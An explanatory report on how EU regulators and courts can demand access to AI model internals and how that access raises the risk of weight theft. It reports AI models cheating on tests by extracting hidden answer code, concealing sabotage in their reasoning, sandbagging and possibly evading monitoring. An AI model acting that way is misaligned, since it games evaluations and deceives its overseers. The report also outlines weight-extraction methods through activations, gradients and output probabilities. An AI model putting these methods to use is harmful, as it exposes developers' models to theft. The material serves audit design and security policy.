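# Regulator and Court Access to AI Model Internals, and the Risk It Adds to Model Weights

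## What is inspected and how inspection can expose it

Regulators and courts sometimes have to look inside an AI model to decide whether the company that trained it (its developer) has broken the law, and some can now require access. In the European Union, the European Commission has this power, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the power comes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other produce evidence. Developers normally show outsiders only a user interface. A model's internals are everything behind that interface: the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), the values the model computes as it runs, the source code, the training records and the system that serves the model to customers.

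Weights need the most protection because anyone who copies them can run and alter the model without the developer. An inspection brings more people and machines into contact with the weights and sometimes creates new copies. Each added person, machine or copy raises the chance that someone unauthorized obtains the weights. The size of the increase depends largely on whether the added people and machines meet the security standard expected of the developer.

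### What each part is worth to a thief

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers, and repeats this through many layers until it has a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The stored numbers are called weights, and training adjusts them using an enormous body of text. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, is the main public study of how to protect them. It concentrates on weights because they embody everything expensive about a model, and it cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only two other things: computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture (the plan by which the weights fit together), which a thief might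 infer from the weights. The developer's monitoring would not cover a stolen copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that stolen weights could circulate without any of the original safeguards.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for one input. A gradient is the rate at which a chosen score, the "loss", changes as a weight changes. Inspectors want both because activations can show what a model represents internally and gradients help to find inputs that trigger bad behaviour. A few of either are of little use to a thief, but a large number can reveal the weights. Much of a model consists of steps of the form y = Wx, where x is a list of n input numbers, W is a table of weights and y is the result. Someone who records x and y for n independent inputs can solve for W exactly, apart from rounding. If n is 10,000, a few long documents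 could supply enough recordings, because the model computes a new x for every token.

Gradients can expose the weights even faster. An inspector who may choose any loss function could choose the sum of the squared weights, whose gradient with respect to each weight is twice that weight. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through a tool that accepts an arbitrary loss function, even if it returns only the loss. It is less clear whether outsiders could extract them through an ordinary customer interface. Researchers have recovered one component, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models that way, but the experts RAND interviewed ranged from calling full extraction very easy to calling it obviously infeasible.

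Source code and training records can teach a thief how to build such models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that stolen weights give immediate capability, while a stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. According to the study, such methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of these ideas are short enough to convey in a brief conversation or read off a screen, so they lack the protection that large file size can give weights.

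A request for "all training records" can also unintentionally include dozens of nearly complete models. Developers save checkpoints during training, and each checkpoint is a full set of the model's weights at that point. RAND lists leftover checkpoints among the poorly guarded copies that let a thief bypass the main defences.

### How large a weight file is

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models had already reached or passed that size. A terabyte fits on a portable drive the size of a wallet and takes about two and a quarter hours to send over a network connection of one gigabit per second.

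Running the model is harder because all the weights have to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Common data-centre accelerators hold roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes (GB) each, so one terabyte of weights needs at least four of the largest or thirteen of the smallest, plus room for the activations. A thief can take the drive and rent a server later, but an inspector who receives a copy needs the server from the first day and will probably rent it from a cloud company, which adds another organisation to the arrangement.

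A thief may also need to take much less than a terabyte. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will keep only four bits of each weight, which halves the file to 500 GB, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to confer dangerous capabilities, which leaves 125 GB. Its rule of thumb is to plan for an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports compression of well over sixteen times with little loss, by dropping the usual requirement that the compressed file run efficiently. Size can slow a thief who has to smuggle the weights out over a slow connection, but it is almost no obstacle to someone who has them on a drive.

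### Examining, holding and copying

Disputes over inspection often confuse three arrangements that carry very different risks. Permission to examine is a right to look at the model or run tests on it. Custody is control of the machines that hold the weights. Possession of a copy means having a file that works independently of any other copy. An expert at a terminal in the developer's office has only permission to examine. A cloud company that hosts the developer's servers has much of the custody but usually no permission to examine anything. An expert who takes the weights home on a drive has a copy and custody of it, and a court can later withdraw permission without getting the file back.

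Developers already separate working with a model from direct access to its weights for their own staff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes limiting how many people can reach the weights on their own authority. Ordinary development work would go through interfaces that engineers can then harden against theft. An outside inspector could use the same kind of interface, since the idea doesn't depend on the user being an employee, although some questions need deeper access than others.

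Confidentiality also needs to be distinguished from security, and the word has two meanings. Lawyers use it for a duty not to disclose, while security engineers use it for the state of data that remains undisclosed, whatever anyone has promised. Statutes and court orders mostly use the legal sense. This duty binds only the person who owes it and works through the threat of punishment, so it can deter an official from selling a file but does not stop a burglar or a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. Stopping them takes security measures such as locks, encryption, guards and limits on what can leave the room. An expert can keep a strict promise of secrecy and still store the weights on a badly protected laptop. If the laptop is stolen, a court may award damages, but it cannot retrieve weights that strangers have already copied.

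### RAND's security levels and its list of attacks

How much security is enough depends on the attacker, so RAND grades protection by the type of attacker it is meant to stop. Each of its five levels includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | A rule that bears on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try everyone at random | Access to the weights leaves a log entry |
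| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | The security team reviews every vendor; the data centre restricts and logs visitors |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | No third-party service has access to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Third parties never get access to the weights or the protected site |
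| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody, however trusted, works on the system alone |

RAND claims only that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers in question, and for SL5 it requires just a plausible claim that the system can. RAND also thought SL5 could not be achieved in 2024. Its experts agreed strongly on the two lowest levels but little on the two highest.

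RAND's rules for SL3 and SL4 are hard to reconcile with inspection. Under a literal reading, a developer at SL4 that lets a court's expert work directly on the weights no longer meets SL4. But RAND does not present its levels as a compliance regime, and it allows outsiders some access. From SL3 upwards, it calls for the developer to hire an elite outside team, give it employee credentials and the system's code, and have it attack the system. The developer chooses this team for its skill in security, but in a compelled inspection someone else may choose the outsiders, for other reasons.

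The same study lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways to steal weights, in nine groups. They include malicious code, stolen credentials, flawed or bypassed access controls, attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping, physical break-ins, and the use of suppliers and human agents. Inspection by a regulator or court is not among them, but two entries come close. "Organizational leverage" covers an adversary who gains financial or legal power over a developer, for instance by investing in it, and uses that power to force access. "Organizationally approved access" covers access that some of the developer's own executives knowingly grant, often for money and in secret. RAND's only example of approved access is Carnivore, an internet wiretap that the FBI operated with court authorisation. The list therefore includes lawful state access as an example of executives cooperating, but contains no analysis of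 what happens when a public authority compels them.

Elsewhere, RAND mentions that an attacker could use third-party auditors' privileged access to internal networks as a stepping stone. It is also "particularly concerned" about emergency access for legal departments and law enforcement, which can bypass many defences at once and is often held by people with little technical training. The gap in the list is probably there because RAND wrote for developers securing their own systems and set government action aside.

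The 2024 levels still apply to weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for know-how, with 44 attack vectors, which they describe as an extension of the earlier framework. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than twenty leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needs. The ten most important items included confidential computing (running code inside hardware that shields the data it works on), protocols for auditing AI companies, and a tamper-proof module to hold weights. All three would make inspections safer, but in 2026 they were still listed as things to develop. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits.

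### The people an inspection adds

A developer might keep its 1 TB model file in one data centre, where forty employees can reach it. If a regulator demands an inspection and a company suing the developer wins a court order to examine the same model, thieves gain several routes that don't require an attack on the developer's own defences. A thief could use a forged email to fool a regulatory official who has login details. The regulator's outside expert may connect from a laptop that already carries malicious software. The opposing lawyers store test results on their firm's document system, and if those results include activations in bulk, a thief could use them to rebuild part of the model. The lawyers' own expert is worth bribing because they can recognise a valuable training method on sight. A drive lodged as a court exhibit ends up in a store designed for paper. Administrators at the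 vendor that hosts the test server can reach everything on it. Similarly, in one of RAND's supplier cases, thieves entered the retailer Target through the company that serviced its heating and air conditioning.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the forty employees has a 0.5% chance per year of being compromised by an attacker, independently of the others, and that one compromise is enough to lose the weights. The yearly risk is then 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. Adding twenty people with equally good security raises it to 26%, while adding twenty with a 2% chance each raises it to 45%. In this example, the newcomers' weaker security adds more risk than their number does. The calculation also assumes that everyone can reach the whole weight file, which a hardened interface prevents.

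Some of RAND's experts held that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The SL3 benchmark is 50 people with direct access on an isolated network and 20 who can make copies. An inspection team of a dozen would noticeably enlarge either group.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both can be true if passing on a file that one legitimately holds does not count as theft. Neither leak involved a regulator or a court, so concern about inspections is based on how attackers have broken into other organisations, including some public bodies that held sensitive files.

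Inspection adds no risk of exposing weights that the developer has already published. RAND says that securing specific copies of them no longer has any value, and a regulator can download them like anyone else. The developer may still hold unpublished source code, training records, checkpoints and later versions of the model, and an inspection that reaches those can expose them.

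## How much access a question needs

Deeper access usually puts the weights at greater risk, so an inspection should go only as deep as its question requires. With black-box access, the inspector can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the inspector examine or alter the weights, activations and gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, which falls between the two. The inspector submits an analysis, the developer's machines run it on the real weights, and the inspector receives only the results.

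| Access | What the inspector can find out | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the model can do or say a particular thing, but not whether it never would | Almost nothing about the weights; harmful answers and, if the developer shows it, the model's written reasoning |
| Outputs with probabilities | How likely the model is to produce an exact text, even one it rarely produces | The model's dimensions and possibly its final table of weights |
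| Fine-tuning (further training) through an interface | What the model could do after a little more training, including abilities that safety training suppressed | A version without safeguards, open to anyone who steals the inspector's login |
| De facto white-box | Whether the model represents something it does not say; which inputs make it fail, using gradients to guide the search | Much or all of the weights, if the interface returns activations, gradients or loss values in bulk |
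| On-site white-box | The same, plus analyses that no interface provides for, and whether the file matches the model on sale | The weights, to anyone who can get data out of the room; know-how, to anyone who can remember it |
| A copy of the weights | The same, on the inspector's own machines and without the developer's cooperation | The whole model, for as long as the copy exists |

The rows overlap a little, since a fine-tuning interface may return no probabilities. The table leaves out what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. For some legal questions, these records matter more than anything in the model.

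"Outputs only" also covers a wide range of access. Customers reach a model through filters that block some questions and answers, and they may see only a summary of its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. An inspector can ask to see the full chain of thought, to use a version without safety training, and to have the filters turned off. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts all of this as black-box access, because none of it reveals weights or activations.

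### How an interface can leak weights

Many tests take fewer attempts when the inspector can see the model's probabilities. If a model gives a certain one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, an inspector who sees only outputs needs about 10,000 attempts to observe it once, but one attempt is enough to read its probability.

Complete outputs also reveal something about the weights. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the list has 8,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each output is then a list of 100,000 scores, but those scores are all computed from only 8,000 numbers, so no collection of outputs can contain more than 8,000 linearly independent lists. Anyone who gathers enough complete outputs can count the independent ones to find the model's width, which is the length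 of the internal list, and can then work out the table up to a change of coordinates.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2024) used this weakness to recover the table, known as the embedding matrix, from OpenAI models. The attacker pays only for the queries. In the example, the table holds 800 million weights, or 0.08% of a model with a trillion, so the thief is still very far from having a working copy. An operator can make the attack harder by returning fewer probabilities, rounding them or capping the number of queries, but each measure also removes some of the precision an inspector wants.

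A rule against sharing weights is a poor test of whether an interface is safe. Casper and colleagues call such a rule neither necessary nor sufficient, and they think sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless. Activations and gradients shared in bulk can leak far more.

Code that an inspector submits can also expose a model's internals. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), the auditor is a language model that sends short programs to a tool and gets back a medical model's predictions. The designers cut off access to weights, files and the network, and capped each call at 60 seconds and 20,000 characters of output. They also blocked several programming features that might have let the auditor look inside the tool, but they describe this as a guard rather than a security boundary.

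### The argument that black-box audits are insufficient

Casper and colleagues make the fullest case for going deeper. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. A trigger phrase of five tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10²⁵ possible forms. Inspectors have to guess which inputs matter, and rare failures such as backdoors (behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off) escape them.
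2. Queries can prove that a failure exists. Without extra assumptions, no finite number of them can prove that one doesn't.
3. Queries reach the whole product at once, so an inspector can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.
4. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them and leave the underlying flaw alone.
5. When a language model explains its own decision, the explanation often fails to match the computation behind it.
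6. White-box methods reduce these weaknesses. Gradients guide the search for bad inputs, interpretability tools look for what the model represents internally, and fine-tuning brings out suppressed abilities.
7. Developers can allow all this without letting the weights leave their servers, at a risk comparable to that of existing practices.

They conclude that auditors should have more access when an audit is meant to be more thorough, and should disclose the access they had so that readers can interpret the result.

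Sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its users, shows what access to activations adds. A black-box inspector who suspects that a model treats conservatives and liberals differently can only collect conversations and look for a difference. An inspector with the activations can check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If no classifier can find one, the model has no basis for treating the two groups differently, and that is better evidence than any number of even-handed answers.

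The first five steps are hard to dispute. When the paper appeared in 2024, the case for white-box methods rested partly on expected progress, at least for language models. The paper concedes that gradients are awkward to use on text because words, unlike pixel colours, can't change by small amounts. It also acknowledges that some black-box attacks are competitive and that nobody had scaled up a thorough analysis of a network's mechanisms.

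The security claim depends on technical, physical and legal safeguards. The technical safeguards are research interfaces that run white-box analyses remotely. In one version, auditors get full access to a mock model, develop their tests on it, and then submit them to run on the real one. The physical safeguard is a secure room at the developer's site. As a precedent, the paper cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The legal safeguards are borrowed from financial auditing and include confidentiality clauses, written terms of engagement, and conflict-of-interest rules that a public authority enforces. With these safeguards, the paper argues, auditors need not pose more risk than employees, and perhaps pose less, since rival developers constantly recruit each other's staff.

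Casper and colleagues say that building an interface that is at once comprehensive, flexible and secure is an open research problem. They doubt that developers could hold outsiders to protective rules as firmly as their own staff without some external legal structure. The comparison with employees also holds only if the auditors' equipment and accounts are as well protected as the employees'.

### What outside evaluators get

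In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually had black-box access, little information they could verify, and days rather than weeks to work. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluation company Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The code also calls for "appropriate" access to the model but does not specify what that means in practice.

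The paper tries to fill that gap with three access levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access, including queries to earlier checkpoints, the full chain of thought and a version without safety training. Evaluators get basic information and at least 20 business days. It suits minor updates and low-risk models.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning without filters, probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and a view of how the safety filters respond. It suits models with a significant jump in capability.
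- **AL3** adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a loss function of the evaluator's choice, a detailed account of the training data, and more than 20 business days. It suits cases in which the decision to release a model depends on the result, or in which privacy-preserving tools can support such access.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" of frontier companies and unlikely to pose significant security risks. That seems fair for the weights, because probabilities leak at most a small part of them, but an unfiltered fine-tuned model is dangerous even without its weights if someone else gets into the evaluator's account. Charnock and colleagues call AL3 experimental, and found no public evidence that an outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. AL3 also includes a custom loss function, which RAND warned could let an engineer extract the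 weights, so a developer that offers this feature would have to restrict which functions it accepts or what they return.

Access has changed for one evaluator, the American research organisation METR. In April 2025 it tested OpenAI's o3 before release and reported that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning it could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. METR also said it had limited access to information that was important for interpreting its results. It had relatively little time for the tests and used only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and take many steps), and it expected that more effort could have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

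By June 2026 METR's access had widened. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and information about incidents inside OpenAI, but no activations, gradients or weights. The extra material affected what METR could say. The model often cheated on its tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a person about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, which is the figure an inspector who saw only the scores would have read.

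METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since monitoring that catches open misbehaviour might also catch something worse. It would worry more about a later model that seemed better behaved, because that model might only have learned to evade monitoring. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle whether it has, because that would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI also had a legal right to block any conclusion that relied on confidential information, so METR tells readers not to treat its report as formal oversight.

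The chain of thought can be very informative without exposing any weights. When AISI tested the same model, it found that monitors given the model's reasoning were much more reliable than monitors given only its actions, according to the trade outlet Forkast. In 76% of cases where the model continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it.

### Whether deeper access changes the findings

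In the best-known experiment on this, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored it and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that interpretability tools could recover the objective, but that simply asking the model never worked under realistic conditions. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the teams' skill, but the experiment shows that auditors can sometimes find an objective that a model does not reveal when asked.

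Sandbagging looks harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group prepared ten models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second group tried to identify those that did. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise the outcome as a failure of black-box access. The study itself gives no detection rates, because it had only one group doing the detecting and could not repeat the game once that group knew the answers. It also cautions that a method that works in hindsight might not have worked in the blind test.

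In AuditBench, the largest of the three comparisons, the three best tools were all black-box, and they outperformed tools that needed deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation. An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools. These tools used a second model to write many varied prompts and departed from the normal chat format, for instance by writing the first words of the model's answer for it.

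The white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had only mild training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by an average of nearly four percentage points. One reason was that the investigator often failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. For example, a tool might flag features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator would keep asking general questions about puzzles.

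These figures measure how much each tool helped one fairly small AI agent, so they may understate what skilled people could do with the same access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found in 2025 that humans were still better than AI at detection. The models in the main AuditBench results were all made from one open model with 70 billion weights. Their creators planted each behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. Even with these limits, a regulator should ask for control over the input format before it asks for activations. Many customers lack that control, and granting it exposes no weights.

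A model's internals can still hold information that is missing from its outputs. In an example from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a user asks a model what the user's gender is, and the model replies that it has no information, even though its activations carry a strong signal for "female". The paper's examples were chosen for clarity. The decisive evidence can also be outside the model, in its training data. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it favoured, but checking the training data revealed signs of it.

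### Whether a regulator needs the weights

In March 2026 the European Commission published a draft regulation that listed model weights among the things the Commission could ask to access. The comments it received in April covered both sides of the dispute.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the provision. Uuk (2026), writing for the institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argues that testing through an interface cannot identify some systemic risks. He cites METR's account of its o3 evaluation and Charnock and colleagues' finding that evaluators rarely see internals. He also asks for access to each model with and without its safety measures, because testing only the released version may not show what the model can do.

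BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Commission to remove third-party access to weights. It argues that regulators elsewhere require developers to keep strict custody of their weights, and that a European demand for weights would set a precedent for governments with weaker security or hostile aims. It adds that having the weights would let a regulator fine-tune and repurpose the model, which goes far beyond assessment. In BSA's view, controlled interfaces with audit trails, joint testing or secure environments could fully meet the regulator's needs while the developer keeps custody.

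Much of this disagreement arises because "access to model weights" can mean either running white-box analyses or receiving a copy of the weights. The evidence for each is quite different. Uuk's sources support better analysis. METR's complaints about o3 concerned time, information and sandbagging, and OpenAI has since met some of them by sharing the raw chain of thought, which is text. Charnock and colleagues want white-box methods for the most serious cases, but recommend that evaluators use them through an interface or on site. In Casper and colleagues' table of techniques, de facto white-box access permits every attack, interpretability method and form of fine-tuning that full white-box access does, and rules out only copying the parameters.

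BSA's claim is a stronger argument against giving inspectors copies of the weights than against white-box analysis. If "controlled API access" means sending questions and reading answers, the sandbagging study is direct evidence that it can fail, and BSA cites no evaluation showing otherwise. A secure environment where inspectors can run white-box methods would give both sides most of what they say they want. It would also allow fine-tuning, which BSA opposes but inspectors may need to find abilities that safety training has suppressed.

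A regulator may still want its own copy of the weights because it distrusts the developer. It may suspect that the developer is giving inspectors a different model from the one it sells, or is watching the tests and adapting to them. It may need to preserve evidence that the company could delete, or to continue its inspection after the developer has stopped cooperating. These problems can usually be solved without giving the regulator a copy. An inspector can compute a digital fingerprint of the weight file on site and compare it with that of the file used to serve customers, and a neutral party can hold a sealed copy. A regulator that asks for its own copy should therefore have to explain which of these problems it faces and why a lesser remedy would not solve it.

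### Three questions, worked through

**Did the model memorise a book?** The model's outputs may be enough to tell. The inspector types in the opening of a passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. A long exact match is strong evidence, but a failure proves little, because a filter may have blocked the text or the inspector may have made too few attempts. An inspector who can see the model's token probabilities doesn't need repeated attempts. The chance that a model reproduces a passage is the product of its probabilities for each successive token, so if it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the chance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Seeing that passage once would take around 200 attempts on average, and testing a thousand such passages would take around 200,000. With the probabilities, the inspector can calculate the chance from one pass over each passage.

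The test needs only one number per token, the probability of the word that comes next in the book. An interface that returns this number and withholds the other 99,999 reveals much less about the model's final table. The test doesn't require activations or a copy of the model. The inspector also needs some comparison texts, since a model can assign high probabilities to clichés and to famous lines that appear widely online. How the book got into the training data is a separate question. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors may need the data itself to judge whether a developer complied with copyright law.

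**Does it have a dangerous capability?** If the model performs the dangerous task when an inspector asks, the shallowest level of access is enough to answer the question. If it fails, it might lack the ability, refuse to use it, hide it, or need better tools. Testing a version without safety training avoids most refusals, and the chain of thought may reveal whether the model is holding back. Fine-tuning through an interface is a stronger test, and it also approximates what a thief could do with stolen weights. If the inspector still seriously suspects sandbagging, they have reason to ask for activations, through a restricted interface or on site. The developer can keep custody of the weights throughout, but these steps produce results and modified models that are themselves hazardous and need their own protection.

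**Was it derived from a rival's model?** If "derived" means that the developer started from the rival's weights and trained them further, the best test is to compare the two sets of weights. Training normally begins from random values, so the weights of two independently trained models should be nearly uncorrelated. For two unrelated tables of 100 million numbers, the chance correlation is around 0.0001, and even a correlation of 0.1 would be very hard to explain innocently. A developer can disguise copied weights by reordering the model's internal units, which need not change its behaviour, so the comparison has to account for reordering. It also requires access to both sets of weights, but it can run on a machine that neither side controls and return a single score, so no expert has to hold either file.

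An easier first check is to compare the two models' output probabilities. Models with the same final table produce scores that follow the same pattern, so the property that reveals a model's width can also reveal a shared origin, unless later training has altered the table too much. If the accusation is instead that the developer trained a new model on the rival's answers, the two models' weights may show no resemblance, so the inspector should ask for the developer's training records and the rival's logs of who sent it questions.

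## How the European Commission can demand access to a model

The European Commission decides how deep a compulsory inspection goes. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives it this power over general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act has placed duties on the developers of these models since August 2025. For the first year, the Commission's AI Office could engage with them only informally (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to compel them to cooperate.

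### From a request for documents to a fine

The European Commission publishes the current wording of the Act's articles on requests for information (*Article 91*), evaluations (*Article 92*) and fines (*Article 101*). An inspection normally begins under Article 91, when the Commission asks the developer for documentation the Act already requires the developer to draw up, or for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, specify the information wanted, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

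The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it sends the request. It may hold another before it asks for access to the model, to learn about the developer's internal testing, safeguards and procedures for reducing risk. This second dialogue is the best opportunity for a developer that wants to keep its weights on its own machines, because the developer can propose a shallower form of access before the Commission commits itself in writing. BSA, the software trade association, wanted the Commission to hold this dialogue every time and use it to settle what level of access was necessary, but the final rules leave the dialogue optional.

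If documents and talks don't settle the matter, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but it doesn't need the Board's agreement. The evaluation must have one of two purposes. The first is to check whether the developer complies with the Act, which is allowed only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of computer, communications and internet companies, argued that access to a model should be a last resort. That fairly describes compliance checks, but the same rule doesn't seem to apply to systemic risks, because Article 92 doesn't require the Office to ask for documents before investigating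 them.

To access the model, the Commission then has to adopt a decision that gives its legal basis, purpose and reasons, sets a deadline and mentions the fines for refusal. A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for withholding information or refusing access, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

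Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence. BSA objected that there would be no oral hearing or independent hearing officer, both of which are standard in EU competition cases, and the final rules provide neither. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

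A fine also doesn't give the Commission access to the model. In other areas of EU law, the Commission can make a company pay for each further day of refusal, and Article 101 mentions such "periodic penalty payments" in passing. Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft rules specified when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be, and the final rules don't either. A developer with enough money could therefore pay the fine and still refuse access. It would risk losing the European market, though, because the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of an infringement. CCIA Europe argued that the Act gives the Commission no such power over models and asked for the power to be removed, but the Commission kept it.

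### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 allows access through application programming interfaces (APIs, the channels through which one program uses another) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights. The list that does is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 and which has been in force since 10 August. Under its Article 2, access may include:

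- APIs and "internal access";
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- inspecting and modifying the system's state during interaction with the model;
- every level of access that the developer's employees have, and possibly more, since the list is open-ended.

Under the implementing regulation, access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. BSA had asked for a stricter test, that access be "necessary and proportionate" to the stated purpose. CCIA Europe pointed to Article 78 of the Act, which lets authorities request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. The Act ranks above the implementing regulation, so a developer can rely on Article 78. To find out whether a model has memorised a book, for example, the Commission needs only the model's outputs and probabilities, so a demand for its weights would be hard to defend under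 either the regulation or Article 78.

Developers must also make sure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Disputes about security are likely to be about what this requirement allows, because almost every protective measure is a technical constraint. A cap on outgoing data that lets test results through but stops a weight file probably doesn't impede an evaluation. A rule that inspectors may see only final answers probably does, if they are checking whether the model underperforms on purpose.

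The regulation leaves open whether "access to model weights" means running analyses on them or receiving a copy. The Commission has to settle this in each decision, which must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. A developer that wants to keep custody of its weights should therefore try to have that written into the conditions.

BSA read "modify" as permission to alter a model while customers are using it, and asked the Commission to allow inspection only. The final wording covers changes to the system's state "during interaction with the model", which better fits an ordinary laboratory technique. An inspector might change some of a model's activations partway through an answer, for instance to suppress an internal signal that it is being tested, and see whether the answer changes. The stored weights don't change. But the regulation doesn't rule out BSA's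 reading, so a Commission decision demanding access should state that inspectors will work on a separate running copy within the developer's systems.

Many developers run their models on a cloud company's servers, and BSA warned that these developers may have no contractual right to let the Commission in. A model whose weights are public may run on thousands of machines unknown to its developer. BSA proposed limiting the duty to give access to infrastructure that the developer owns or controls, and creating a separate procedure for approaching hosting companies directly. The Commission adopted neither proposal. A developer would be wise to check its hosting contracts before an access decision arrives, since "other constraints" could easily include a clause that keeps inspectors out.

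A decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each answer) and throughput (the amount of text the model produces per second). These requirements can determine whether an evaluation is possible. If inspectors want a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, generating them takes about 23 days at 1,000 tokens per second, but about 11 hours at 50,000. A slow connection could therefore take up the whole inspection even if the developer refused nothing.

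In a suspected case of sandbagging, a well-drafted decision might require the developer to provide the released model and a version without safety training within 15 working days, at 50,000 tokens per second. Inspectors could read activations, run a fixed set of gradient methods and fine-tune the model, all in the developer's data centre. The weights would stay there, and the developer could block any output above an agreed size. Article 2 allows all of these terms but does not require the protective ones.

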